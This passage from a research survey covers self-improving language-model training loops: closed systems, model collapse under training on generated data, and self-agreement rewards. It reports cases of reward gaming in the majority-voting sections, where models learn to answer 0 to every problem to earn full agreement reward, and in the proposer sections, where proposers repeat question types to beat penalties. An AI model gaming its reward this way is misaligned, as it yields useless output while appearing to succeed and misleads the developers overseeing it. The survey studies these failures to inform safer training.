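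Scale means enough memory and computing power. Schaul expects shortages of both to be temporary and concentrates on feedback and coverage. In 2024 he thought no existing method of training language models had good enough feedback for a closed system. He proposed that the agent play many narrow "language games", each with fixed rules and a score, because it is easier to design a reliable score for one narrow task than for language in general. This approach would still need a way to choose which games were worth playing.

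The paper offers an argument, not a proof or an experiment. It calls the conditions necessary in one place and treats them as sufficient in another. They are also strict enough not to conflict with the data-processing inequality. For example, an agent in a closed system could master the rules of parking appeals only if someone had already put those rules into its weights or its feedback. Part of the apparent disagreement with Wang and colleagues comes from how each paper defines a closed system. Schaul allows it to contain a verifier, whereas Wang and colleagues count checking against the truth as an outside signal.

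### The imagined proof and the real one

Schaul's example of a closed system is one designed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. In it, an agent reads and writes mathematical statements and proofs. The system contains a collection of theorems and conjectures, along with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The agent earns one point each time Lean verifies a new proof of a statement in the collection.

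The agent can also invent lemmas, smaller results that may help with later proofs, and store them in a second collection that starts out empty. Over time it might learn to break theorems into parts and write reusable lemmas, which would let it prove more and more of the first collection. If it eventually proves the Riemann hypothesis, the observer stops the system. Schaul points out that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback, because a proof checker does not become less reliable as the agent improves.

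According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, a 17-million-line Lean file he produced with the company's model Claude. The Lean community certified it the next day. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and separate programs then checked the proof. The hypothesis had gone unproved for more than 160 years and the check took a day, an extreme case of verification being easier than generation.

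The work partly resembled Schaul's system. Claude wrote mathematics in a form that Lean could check, and a correct proof needed no new observations of the world. But the process was not closed. In a note quoted by the newsletter thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes combining two ideas that already worked in a simpler setting and guiding Claude to a similar situation in the full problem. Claude then went far beyond him, for example by suggesting how long a crucial chain of steps should be. The note's timeline begins with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October. Claude had also attempted the hypothesis earlier. Anthropic says that attempt produced only a partial result, and the company's mathematicians studied that result to see how it related to earlier work.

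So a person chose the approach, and results from other researchers entered the process along the way. None of these accounts describes Claude training on its own proofs during the work, as the agent in Schaul's system would. Anthropic declined to comment for Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The proof is strong evidence that a model can derive distant consequences of known mathematics, but it doesn't show whether a closed loop could have found it alone. Mathematicians also don't yet know how new its ideas are. Jonathan Keating of Oxford thought at first glance that the ingredients were completely different from those of OpenAI's earlier result, while his colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of the proof relied on existing techniques.

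### Learnable information gain

Wang and colleagues propose a measure of whether a loop is still producing anything new, which they call learnable information gain. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then use it to score the data from that round and the next by how hard each token is to predict. The gain is the average score of the new data minus the average score of the old.

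If the small model fits the old data perfectly and the texts have similar lengths, the gain for round t is

C_t = KL(p_t ‖ p_{t−1}) + H(p_t) − H(p_{t−1}).

p_t is the distribution of the data in round t. The KL divergence measures how far the distribution has moved, and the entropy H measures how varied it is. Suppose 90% of the assistant's practice appeals in one round are about unclear signs and 10% are about broken meters, and the next round has equal numbers of each. The divergence is

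0.5 log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.74 bits.

The entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1, an increase of 0.53. The gain is therefore 0.74 + 0.53 = 1.27 bits.

If the rounds happen in the opposite order, the divergence is 0.53 bits and the entropy falls by 0.53, so the gain is zero. The two rounds are clearly different, but the later one contains nothing harder for the small model to predict. A gain of zero can therefore mean that the loop is repeating itself or that it is narrowing. The narrowing could be harmful, or the model could be settling on the right method, and the measure cannot distinguish these two cases because it does not depend on whether answers are correct.

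Random text would also count as new under this definition. If tokens are chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, any predictor needs at least 15.6 bits per token on average to encode them, far more than for ordinary writing. The word "learnable" in the measure's name is therefore misleading. Liu and colleagues' measure separates structure from noise in principle, but this one counts both as new. In practice, a loop's other filters should remove most gibberish, but they may not remove questions that are just odd or confused.

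### Fifteen rounds of training

Wang and colleagues tested the measure on Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion weights, over 15 rounds of practice in mathematics. The gain reached zero at round 3 and accuracy peaked at round 4. They gave five versions of the model the same 500 unseen problems, with eight attempts at each, to see how its range of solutions changed.

| Round | Correct on one attempt (%) | Correct at least once in eight (%) | Different correct methods per problem |
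|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.58 | 73.8 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.30 | 74.6 | 2.74 |
| 4 | 42.99 | 75.4 | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.28 | 68.6 | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.93 | 55.6 | 1.41 |

Accuracy had already fallen by almost five points at round 8, although Wang and colleagues date the decline from round 9. They suggest that once new data resemble the old, the model is mostly training on outputs it was already likely to produce. Sampling and filtering leave out the unlikely ones, so correct but unusual methods gradually disappear. The fall in the number of different correct methods supports this explanation.

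The experiment is weaker evidence about closed loops than it first appears. The paper introduces it as a run of R-Zero, but elsewhere identifies it as a simpler loop that marks answers against known correct ones. Those answers gave the loop outside information in every round, so the data-processing inequality cannot explain why it got worse. In a separate run, R-Zero itself, which had no access to correct answers, peaked at 48.74% in round 9 and fell to 44.32% by round 15. It therefore did better, and for longer, than the loop that had them. The two loops differ in several ways, including how they select questions, but the comparison suggests that reliable grading is not enough to keep a loop improving.

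Four other methods, including STaR and the Absolute Zero Reasoner, also improved, levelled off and then declined. The simpler loop followed the same pattern when tested with a Llama model or on programming problems. Elsewhere in the paper, the untrained Qwen model scores 67.96% on a test from the same mathematics collection, well above any score in these runs. The marking or the test conditions must have been different, so the scores here are best used for comparing rounds.

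To prevent the decline, Wang and colleagues stop training when the gain stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. Across the six methods, the gain first fell below that level one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping by this rule gave an average accuracy of 46.32%, compared with 39.01% after all 15 rounds. Testing each round on unseen problems and stopping when accuracy no longer improved gave 47.01%, so the rule is mainly useful when developers have no good test set. The rule can also miss a change of subject. When a loop switched from mathematics to programming, the warning from a small model trained on the old mathematics data came two rounds after accuracy peaked.

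The researchers then gave problems from public mathematics collections to a version of the loop that used their measure both to select data and to decide when to stop. They chose problems that were unlike the previous round's data but similar to ones the model had got wrong. They supplied only the questions, and the model wrote and graded its own answers. Its average mathematics score still rose from 53.55 to 55.67, so new questions helped even without their answers.

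## Loss of variety when models train on model output

Wang and colleagues' loop lost correct but unusual methods even with reliable grading. Similar losses can occur without grading, when each model learns from text or images that an earlier model produced. The decline over repeated rounds of training on model output is called model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an early stage, in which a model loses the least common cases, from a late stage, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

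Collapse is easy to confuse with overfitting, forgetting and other problems. A model overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones, which can happen in a single round of training on human data. Forgetting comes from training on something new, whereas collapse can occur even if the task never changes. A proposer may also set a narrower range of tasks because a few kinds earn the most reward, though it might still be able to write the others if asked.

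### How sampling removes rare cases

Suppose one parking appeal in 1,000 comes from a driver whose car had been stolen, and the virtual assistant generates 1,000 practice appeals in realistic proportions. Each has a 0.999 chance of being about something else, so the chance that none involves a stolen car is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

Suppose the next model gives each kind of appeal a probability equal to its share of the sample. If the sample has no stolen-car appeals, the model gives them a probability of zero, so neither it nor any later model that learns only from its output can generate one. If the sample does include some, they can still disappear in the next round. The chance that they have disappeared is about 53% after two rounds and 84% after ten.

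This process is not biased against stolen cars. Their average share over many runs stays at one in 1,000, because they vanish from most runs but become more common in a few. If the rounds continue for long enough, only one kind of appeal will remain.

That end state can be very distant. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that the expected number of rounds before total collapse grows with the sample size. With two equally common kinds of appeal and 1,000 samples a round, it is about 1,400 rounds. For samples the size of the public web, which holds around a quadrillion tokens, they calculate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of the collapse. But a rare case can vanish much sooner, because its survival depends on how many times it appears. Something that appears once in a quadrillion samples still has a 37% chance of being absent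 from the next quadrillion.

### The same loss in a bell curve

A model can also lose variety when it fits a smooth curve instead of counting. Suppose the lengths of appeal letters follow a normal distribution with variance σ², and a model fits a normal curve to 100 letters by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those letters most probable. Its estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean sits in the middle of those particular letters, so the distances from it are slightly too small on average. For n samples, the expected estimate is

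((n − 1)/n)σ²,

or 0.99σ² for 100 letters. If each new model fits 100 letters drawn from the previous model's curve, the expected variance after 100 generations is 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37 of the original. Very long and very short letters become much rarer.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias and keeps the expected variance constant. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but increases and decreases of equal size produce a net loss. For example, a factor of 1.5 followed by one of 0.5 leaves 0.75 of the original variance. With 100 samples per generation, a typical run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 generations, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average constant. With maximum likelihood, which adds the bias, a typical run has about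 13% left.

### The 2024 experiment

In a study published in Nature in July 2024, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a Meta language model with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write 64 more tokens after each block, which gave an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next model trained on that dataset and generated another, and so on. They repeated the whole experiment five times.

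They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. A model that chose evenly among 34 tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 34. Training on the real articles lowered OPT-125M's perplexity from 115 to 34. Training on generated text then raised it by an amount the paper gives as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Schaeffer and colleagues, discussing a 2023 version of the study, describe a rise followed by a plateau between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's level. In a second version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and the damage was minor. However, this version used ten passes through the data instead of five, so the retained data may not account for all of the difference.

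The decline was obvious in some of the text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Across generations, the models lost variety, producing more and more text that the first model would have rated as very likely. They also added errors of their own, with a growing amount of text that the first model would never have written.

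Part of the narrowing may have come from how the models generated text. They used beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations instead of sampling in proportion to probability, so the output favoured common text even before any training on it. A low temperature has a similar sharpening effect. The experiment shows that a small model can deteriorate in this way, but it does not separate the effect of sampling from the effect of choosing likely text.

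### Replaced or accumulated data

The theory in the Nature paper assumes that each model trains only on output from the model just before it, but on the web, new text usually joins old text instead of replacing it. The paper's printed formula for this assumption was wrong, and *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed it the following year.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old training data with adding to it. They trained language models of 9 million to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new set of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, error on the test stories rose with every generation. When the new stories were added to the old ones, error stayed level or fell. Adding stories also gave the models more data,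 so the researchers trained the replacement models on equally large sets of purely generated stories. Those models still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original TinyStories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping a fixed starting set, not of human writing in particular.

They also proved a bound for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Each round adds the same number of examples, with labels that come from the latest model plus random noise. If E₁ is the first model's expected error, replacing the data gives an error of nE₁ after n rounds. Accumulating it gives

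E₁(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < (π²/6)E₁ ≈ 1.64E₁.

In round i, the newest batch is only 1/i of the data, so its noise moves the model 1/i as far. The error depends on the square of that distance. The table compares the results with those from the same amount of real data, taking the first round's error as 1 and assuming far more examples than features.

| Rounds | Data replaced | Data accumulated | Same amount of real data |
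|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | about 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | about 0.01 |

Accumulating data keeps the error from growing without limit, but accumulating a hundred times as much data does not reduce it, whereas the same amount of real data would have cut it a hundredfold. Accumulation also preserved rare details less well than common ones. In a test with pictures of faces, the accumulating models still produced the main kinds of variation, such as gender, but no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories.

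### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, replied that mixing in real data does not solve the problem if the synthetic share stays constant. They also studied linear regression, but with synthetic labels that come from a slightly wrong rule. For large datasets, the error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c².

Here σ² is the noise in the labels, d is the number of features, n is the number of examples and p is the share of examples that are synthetic. The term c² is the average squared difference between the wrong rule's labels and the right ones. More data shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged.

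With σ² = 1, d = 100, c² = 1 and a tenth of the data synthetic, 10,000 examples give an error of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. A million examples give 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101, so a hundred times as much data only about halves the error. Dohmatob and colleagues warn that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. Under the formula, 1% does leave an error that more data can't remove, but in this example that error is only 0.0001, which would hardly matter to anyone with far fewer than a million examples.

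The two results are compatible because the two groups define collapse differently. Error grows without limit if generated data replaces all earlier data, but stays bounded if it accumulates alongside the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count bounded error as avoiding collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that a fixed share of the data has a fixed flaw and compare the model with one trained only on real data, so they count an error that stops falling as collapse. By that standard, the accumulating models in the table also collapsed.

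Schaeffer and colleagues, whose team shares members with Gerstgrasser's, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same chart as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

Tests on language models leave the size of the effect uncertain. When Dohmatob and colleagues mixed synthetic children's stories into the training data of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, the model improved more slowly as the data grew. They expected its performance to plateau eventually but did not observe this.

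### How much outside data is enough

Much of this theory assumes that developers can tell real data from generated data, which they often cannot do with text from the web. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) studied normal distributions fitted to a growing, unlabelled mixture of both. Even if every new sample is generated, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/n of the original variance, where n is the number of real samples at the start. With 100 real samples, that is 98%, compared with 37% after 100 generations when each batch replaces the last.

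To recover the true distribution, however, the model needs new real data. Turgeman and Tirer prove that it succeeds in the long run exactly when

Σ_t (1 − α_t)(n_t/N_{t+1}) = ∞.

α_t is the expected generated share of batch t, n_t is the size of the batch and N_{t+1} is all the data collected by then. Each term is therefore the fresh real data in one batch as a share of the whole collection. Any constant real share above zero is enough. With batches of equal size, a share that shrinks in proportion to 1/log t also works, but one that shrinks in proportion to 1/√t does not.

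The guaranteed recovery can be very slow. When less than half of each batch is generated, the squared error in the mean falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds, which is as fast as with real data alone. When the generated share α is above a half, the error falls in proportion to 1/t^(2(1−α)). If 90% of each batch is generated, the exponent is 0.2, and cutting the error to a tenth takes 100,000 times as many rounds. Detecting generated text is therefore still useful, even though the loop would eventually recover without it.

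Models may need more human data to preserve rare outcomes. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much human data guarantees stability in models that choose among a fixed list of outcomes. The amount grows steeply as the rarest outcome becomes rarer. If that outcome has a probability of 0.001 and the model samples at a temperature of 1, the guarantee requires more than two million human examples for every synthetic one. No developer could meet this requirement, but the theorem only shows that this amount is sufficient, and much less may be enough in practice.

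*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, maximum likelihood can avoid collapse when data accumulates across rounds, even as the share of real data approaches zero. The number of samples needs to grow only very slowly with the number of rounds. The paper also constructs artificial cases where those assumptions don't hold and collapse happens arbitrarily quickly, even for methods that would find the truth from real data.

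Filtering is another way to bring in outside information. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) pooled 32,768 original pictures, 10,000 generated ones and 10,000 new real ones. A model trained on 40,000 pictures selected using a measure of variety did far better than one trained on 40,000 chosen at random. It also beat the first model, trained only on the original pictures. About four-fifths of the pool was real, so the experiment tested filtering on mostly good data.

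A filter cannot restore cases that the model no longer produces, and it can remove rare cases if it wrongly scores unusual output as bad. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) describes research in which models retrained on output selected by people or a reward model. This selection can prevent collapse, but it also shifts the models towards whatever the selectors prefer. Weak checks, to which Chen, Wang and Qu attribute both model collapse and loss of diversity in self-improving systems, are only part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues' loop lost variety even though it checked answers against correct ones.

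### Deployed models

In early 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues predicted that leading models would not suffer a catastrophic rise in average error, because developers keep their old data, add more and filter it better. They did expect models to lose some rare cases, but could not say how many or how quickly.

The first prediction has held up so far. Cotra and Denain found that prediction error fell faster at OpenAI, which is strong evidence against a general collapse there. But an average over the company's own code provides little evidence about rare cases.

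The experiments that produced collapse used small models or simplified mathematics, and none of these papers identifies a deployed model that collapsed from training on web text. Schaeffer and colleagues do say that loss of diversity is already happening, and cite several studies from 2024. Narrower output from a deployed model would not be enough to show that training on model output was the cause, because fine-tuning and low sampling temperatures can also reduce variety.

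### Narrower tasks and repeated conversations

In a system where a proposer writes practice questions for a solver, the questions can become less varied even if the solver's output does not. R-Zero's proposer earns the highest reward when its questions split the solver's answers evenly, so once it finds a type of question that does this, it can gain more by repeating that type than by trying something new.

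R-Zero's penalty for similar questions only partly prevents the loss of variety. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the system groups similarly worded questions in a batch and reduces each question's reward by its group's share of the batch multiplied by the penalty's strength, λ. If λ is 1, a familiar question that splits the answers evenly and belongs to a group making up a tenth of the batch gets a reward of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, while a new kind of question with 75% agreement gets about 0.5. The penalty also compares questions only within a batch, so the proposer can repeat the same types of question in the next batch.

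*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* measured this narrowing by counting distinct pairs of neighbouring words in R-Zero's questions. The score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It then rose, but the questions had become much longer, and longer questions naturally contain more distinct pairs. The questions also became harder, apparently more from their added length than from a need for deeper reasoning.

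R-Few kept length and variety stable. It used 1% to 5% of a collection of 232,000 human-written examples, or roughly 2,300 to 11,600. With Qwen3-8B-Base, it averaged 55.1 across nine benchmarks with the smaller set and 56.7 with the larger one, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero. R-Few also changed how the solver's questions were selected, so the human examples may not account for the whole gain.

Conversations between models can become repetitive without any training. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that two copies of the model, left to talk with no set task, usually turned to consciousness and then to gratitude and spiritual themes. Each reply becomes part of the prompt for the next, so a slight preference that both copies share can grow over many turns. The weights do not change and each new conversation starts afresh, so this is not model collapse. But a loop that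 collected such conversations as training data could end up with many versions of the same discussion.

### Why average scores can hide the loss

Suppose stolen-car appeals are one request in 1,000, and the assistant correctly handles 80% of them and 90% of all other requests. If it then fails every stolen-car appeal but improves by one percentage point on everything else, its average score rises from 89.99% to 90.91%. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore distinguish the expected error over all cases from the expected error on rare ones. Rare cases often concern small or disadvantaged groups, so a model's average can improve while its treatment of the people it already served least well gets worse.

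An average benchmark score can also hide a loss of variety in the proposer's questions, because benchmarks test the solver's answers and not the range of questions it practises on. R-Zero raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average from 49.9 to 53.7 in the same study that found the sharp fall in variety. The solver can keep improving for a while on a narrow set of questions, and the harm may appear only when it is given other kinds of questions or runs out of useful practice.

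Simple measures of variety do not reliably warn of declining accuracy either. In Wang and colleagues' 15-round run, the spread of rewards, the randomness of the model's choices and two measures of repeated wording all fluctuated without signalling the decline. Counting different correct methods was more informative, but it requires problems with known answers and a way to tell methods apart.

Developers need separate tests for rare cases. A general test of 1,000 requests would contain one stolen-car appeal on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. A set of 200 stolen-car appeals would reveal the loss, but someone has to think of testing for stolen cars or keep enough of the original data to find those appeals there.

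## When a loop rewards agreement instead of truth

Someone has to know what a good answer looks like to test an assistant on stolen-car appeals or to grade its everyday practice. When developers have no answer key, they can reward a model for agreeing with itself, as R-Zero does by treating its solver's most common answer as correct. This proxy for correctness can work well for hundreds of training steps before it fails.

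### Twelve attempts against four

The reward has two common forms. Majority voting gives 1 to every attempt that matches the most common answer and 0 to the rest. A softer form rewards each attempt by the fraction of all attempts that reached the same answer, so if k out of n attempts agree, each of those k receives k/n.

Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times. Twelve attempts share one wrong answer and the other four are correct. Under the softer form, each wrong attempt gets a reward of 12/16 = 0.75 and each correct one gets 0.25. Training then subtracts the group's average reward, 0.625, and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.217. This gives the wrong attempts +0.58 and the correct ones −1.73, so the update makes the mistake more likely and the correct answer less likely. In the next round, perhaps 14 attempts will share the mistake and get 0.875 each. Majority voting has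 the same effect here, because its rewards of 1 and 0 also scale to +0.58 and −1.73.

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, point out that such rewards are least accurate when the model is confidently wrong. They measure the average difference between the reward a model receives and the reward a true answer key would give. In the example, the difference is 0.75 for every attempt. Three-quarters of the total error is undeserved reward for wrong answers, and the rest is reward withheld from correct ones. When Tan and colleagues corrupted the rewards of a small model learning arithmetic, undeserved reward did more harm than an equal amount of withheld reward. Withholding reward only weakens the push towards correct answers, whereas undeserved reward also pushes the model towards wrong ones.

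Repeated updates compound the effect. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate where an update would lead if training ran to its optimum against a fixed vote. If the majority answer starts with probability p, it ends with

p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. In other words, each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, odds of 3 to 1 become 6 to 1 and then 12 to 1, and the probability rises from 75% to 86% and then 92%. Real training steps go only part of the way. But as long as the same answer keeps winning the vote, its probability approaches 1, whether or not it is correct.

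When two answers start almost level, luck can decide between them. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied multiple-choice questions and found that the random make-up of the first few samples largely settles which answer wins. In the simplest case, where each answer has its own adjustable score, the runner-up wins with probability

1 − Φ(g/(s√η)).

Here g is the initial gap between the two scores, η is the size of each training step, s measures the noise in the votes and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If g/(s√η) is 0.5, the runner-up wins 31% of the time. Making the steps a quarter as large doubles the ratio to 1 and lowers its chance of winning to 16%. In a real network the answers share weights, so pushing down the unpopular answers also shifts the gap between the leaders. Hwang and colleagues counted a question as decided once one answer reached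 a probability of 95%. The runs they continued for 300 steps had 1,792 decided questions, and the winning answer never changed in any of them.

### When agreement tracks truth

If the 12 matching attempts had been correct, the same arithmetic would have strengthened the correct answer. Agreement often favours the truth, because correct attempts all reach the same answer while mistakes can differ. If six of the 16 attempts are correct and the other ten are spread evenly over five wrong answers, the correct answer wins the vote even though most of the attempts are wrong.

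Training on one problem at a time with a reward for confidence mostly strengthens whatever the model already preferred. In one study, He and colleagues trained a model this way on each of 25 mathematics problems separately. The correctness of its top answer did not change on 22 of them. The answer went from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one.

However, models usually train on many problems at once, which makes individual wrong votes much less harmful. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared updates based on majority votes with updates based on true answers in five models of 1.7 billion to 8 billion weights. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, less than 1% of the change in a model's output on a problem came from that problem's own update, and the rest came from the other problems in the batch. In one batch for a four-billion-weight Qwen model,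 the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

The harm from wrong votes depends on whether they push the weights in a common direction. If a developer reverses a random share ε of the true grades, the expected update is 1 − 2ε times the correct one. Reversing 30% therefore leaves an expected update that is 40% as large and still points the right way. But when Wilson and colleagues reversed the same share by a fixed rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right, the update no longer pointed the right way. The virtual assistant would have this problem if it assumed that every council allows 28 days to appeal, because that misconception would produce the same error in hundreds of practice cases.

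Their result therefore limits what we can conclude from the 12-against-4 example. A single problem of that kind does little damage in a large, varied batch, but it can do more if the model keeps returning to it or makes the same mistake elsewhere. The result also applies only to individual updates. Over a whole training run, the model trained on true answers still ended up doing better on unseen problems.

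### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote over 32 attempts at each problem. They used three sets of practice problems and tested the model on competitions outside those sets. On two of the sets, voting matched the peak accuracy of training with true answers. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as at the start.

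The third set, DAPO, contains about 17,000 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose as quickly as it did with true answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on true answers kept improving the model. As accuracy collapsed, the voting reward suddenly rose, because the model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem, which earns full marks for agreement without any mathematics.

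*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a three-billion-weight Qwen model that practised science problems under majority voting. One problem asked for a sugar solution of a given concentration. The model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. In another problem, it correctly worked out the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Every attempt at each problem agreed on 0, so the reward was 1 both times. The model could evidently still do the calculations, even though its final answers had become useless.

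He and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with five rewards based on a model's own outputs. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty led to repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Better settings delayed the collapse, but even with the most stable ones it happened after about 1,000 steps.

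In He and colleagues' experiments, majority voting stayed stable with 32 or 128 practice problems and failed with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model with few problems soon settles on an answer to each. All its attempts then earn the same reward, so the reward no longer changes the weights. With a constant supply of new problems, the model keeps earning rewards for further agreement, and giving the same answer to every problem may become the easiest way to reach it. Training on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was usually wrong still improved results on other competitions. That is possible if the mistakes are specific to those problems, as in Wilson and colleagues' account.

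Several methods can delay or prevent the collapse, and most use something from outside the current model. Shafayat and colleagues could stop training near the peak by testing on just 1% of the DAPO problems with known answers. They also took the votes once, from the untrained model, and kept them fixed. This made training more stable at similar accuracy, because the model could no longer change the target by changing its answers. Training only on the easiest third of the problems also helped. Tan and colleagues had several different models vote together, though a mistake shared by all of them would still win the vote. Their method beat the best single-model method by 6.2% and came within 3.6% of training on true answers.

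### The data gate experiments

Loops that write their own problems may also produce some with no definite answer. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a data gate helps in a loop modelled on the Absolute Zero Reasoner. One model, Qwen3-4B-Base, both writes the problems and solves them. The solver's only task is deduction, which here means predicting a Python program's output.

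The researchers varied three parts of the loop:

- The solver makes 16 attempts at each task. Its "grounded" reward is 1 for matching the interpreter's output and 0 otherwise. Its "intrinsic" reward is the share of attempts that agree, as in the 12-against-4 example.
- The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight further attempts. A grounded proposer measures success against the interpreter's output, and an intrinsic one against the output it claimed itself.
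- The gate, like the Absolute Zero Reasoner's, admits a task only if its program runs and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, any task in a readable format enters the training pool.

The gate therefore checks that a task has a stable answer, but the solver's reward need not use that answer.

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment on a twin task, with a tiny language of 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, if x is 3 and y is 5, MAX(ADD(x, 1), y) gives 5. Every valid expression has exactly one whole-number result. The model's pretraining data did not include this language. The table gives the accuracy of the untrained model and of seven training configurations.

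| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Twin task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Intrinsic | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
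| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, all three gated runs learned. The solver reached 0.67 when rewarded for agreement alone, close to the 0.71 it reached when rewarded for matching the truth. All four ungated runs fell almost to zero, whichever rewards they used. On the twin task, only the solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed without a gate. That task's test had 150 expressions, so the standard error is about four percentage points, and the scores of 0.50 and 0.58 are consistent with no change from 0.53. The gains with the gate on are also fairly small relative to that error.

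The contrast shows two separate causes of failure. Without a gate, a proposer can write Python programs whose output changes between runs. For instance, a program that prints an unordered set of words may print "red, blue" in one run and "blue, red" in the next. If the interpreter recorded "red, blue", even a perfect solver can only guess the order. Once such tasks fill the training pool, a grounded reward is mostly noise. The twin language does not allow such programs, so its grounded solvers did not fail.

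Solvers rewarded for agreement failed on both tasks because they got the same reward for agreeing on a wrong answer as on a right one. In the ungated Python runs, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy approached 1 within about 200 steps, which means its attempts agreed almost completely on wrong answers. At that point every attempt gets the same reward, so the reward doesn't push the solver back towards correct answers.

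Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability and that no reward is enough without one. Every gated run was stable, as the first claim predicts. The second claim holds for Python but needs the qualification they give for the twin task, where the language itself serves as the gate. The evidence comes from one model and two narrow tasks, and a gate for parking letters would be much harder to build than one that runs a program twice.

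### A proposer that knows the truth

The Python run with a grounded proposer collapsed faster than the run with an intrinsic one when the gate was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They explain that a proposer with access to the truth concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's attempts agree more easily. The solver never receives the true answers, so cleaner tasks only make it reach a consensus faster, even if that consensus may be wrong.

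This explanation seems incomplete, because a gate also selects clean programs and the gated runs stayed stable. The proposer's reward may be part of the cause. A grounded proposer gets the most reward when the solver is wrong, so it can raise its reward by finding tasks on which the solver's attempts agree on a wrong answer. The experiment does not separate these explanations. On the twin task, the solver rewarded for agreement finished at 0.38 with a grounded proposer and 0.18 with an intrinsic one, so the final scores there show no extra harm from the grounded proposer.

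### A small leak in the gate

Pu and colleagues next let 5% of the failed Python tasks through, with both rewards intrinsic. The gap between reward and accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on validation tasks, which the model did not train on, fell only from 0.674 to 0.668, so a developer watching that score would have seen little wrong.

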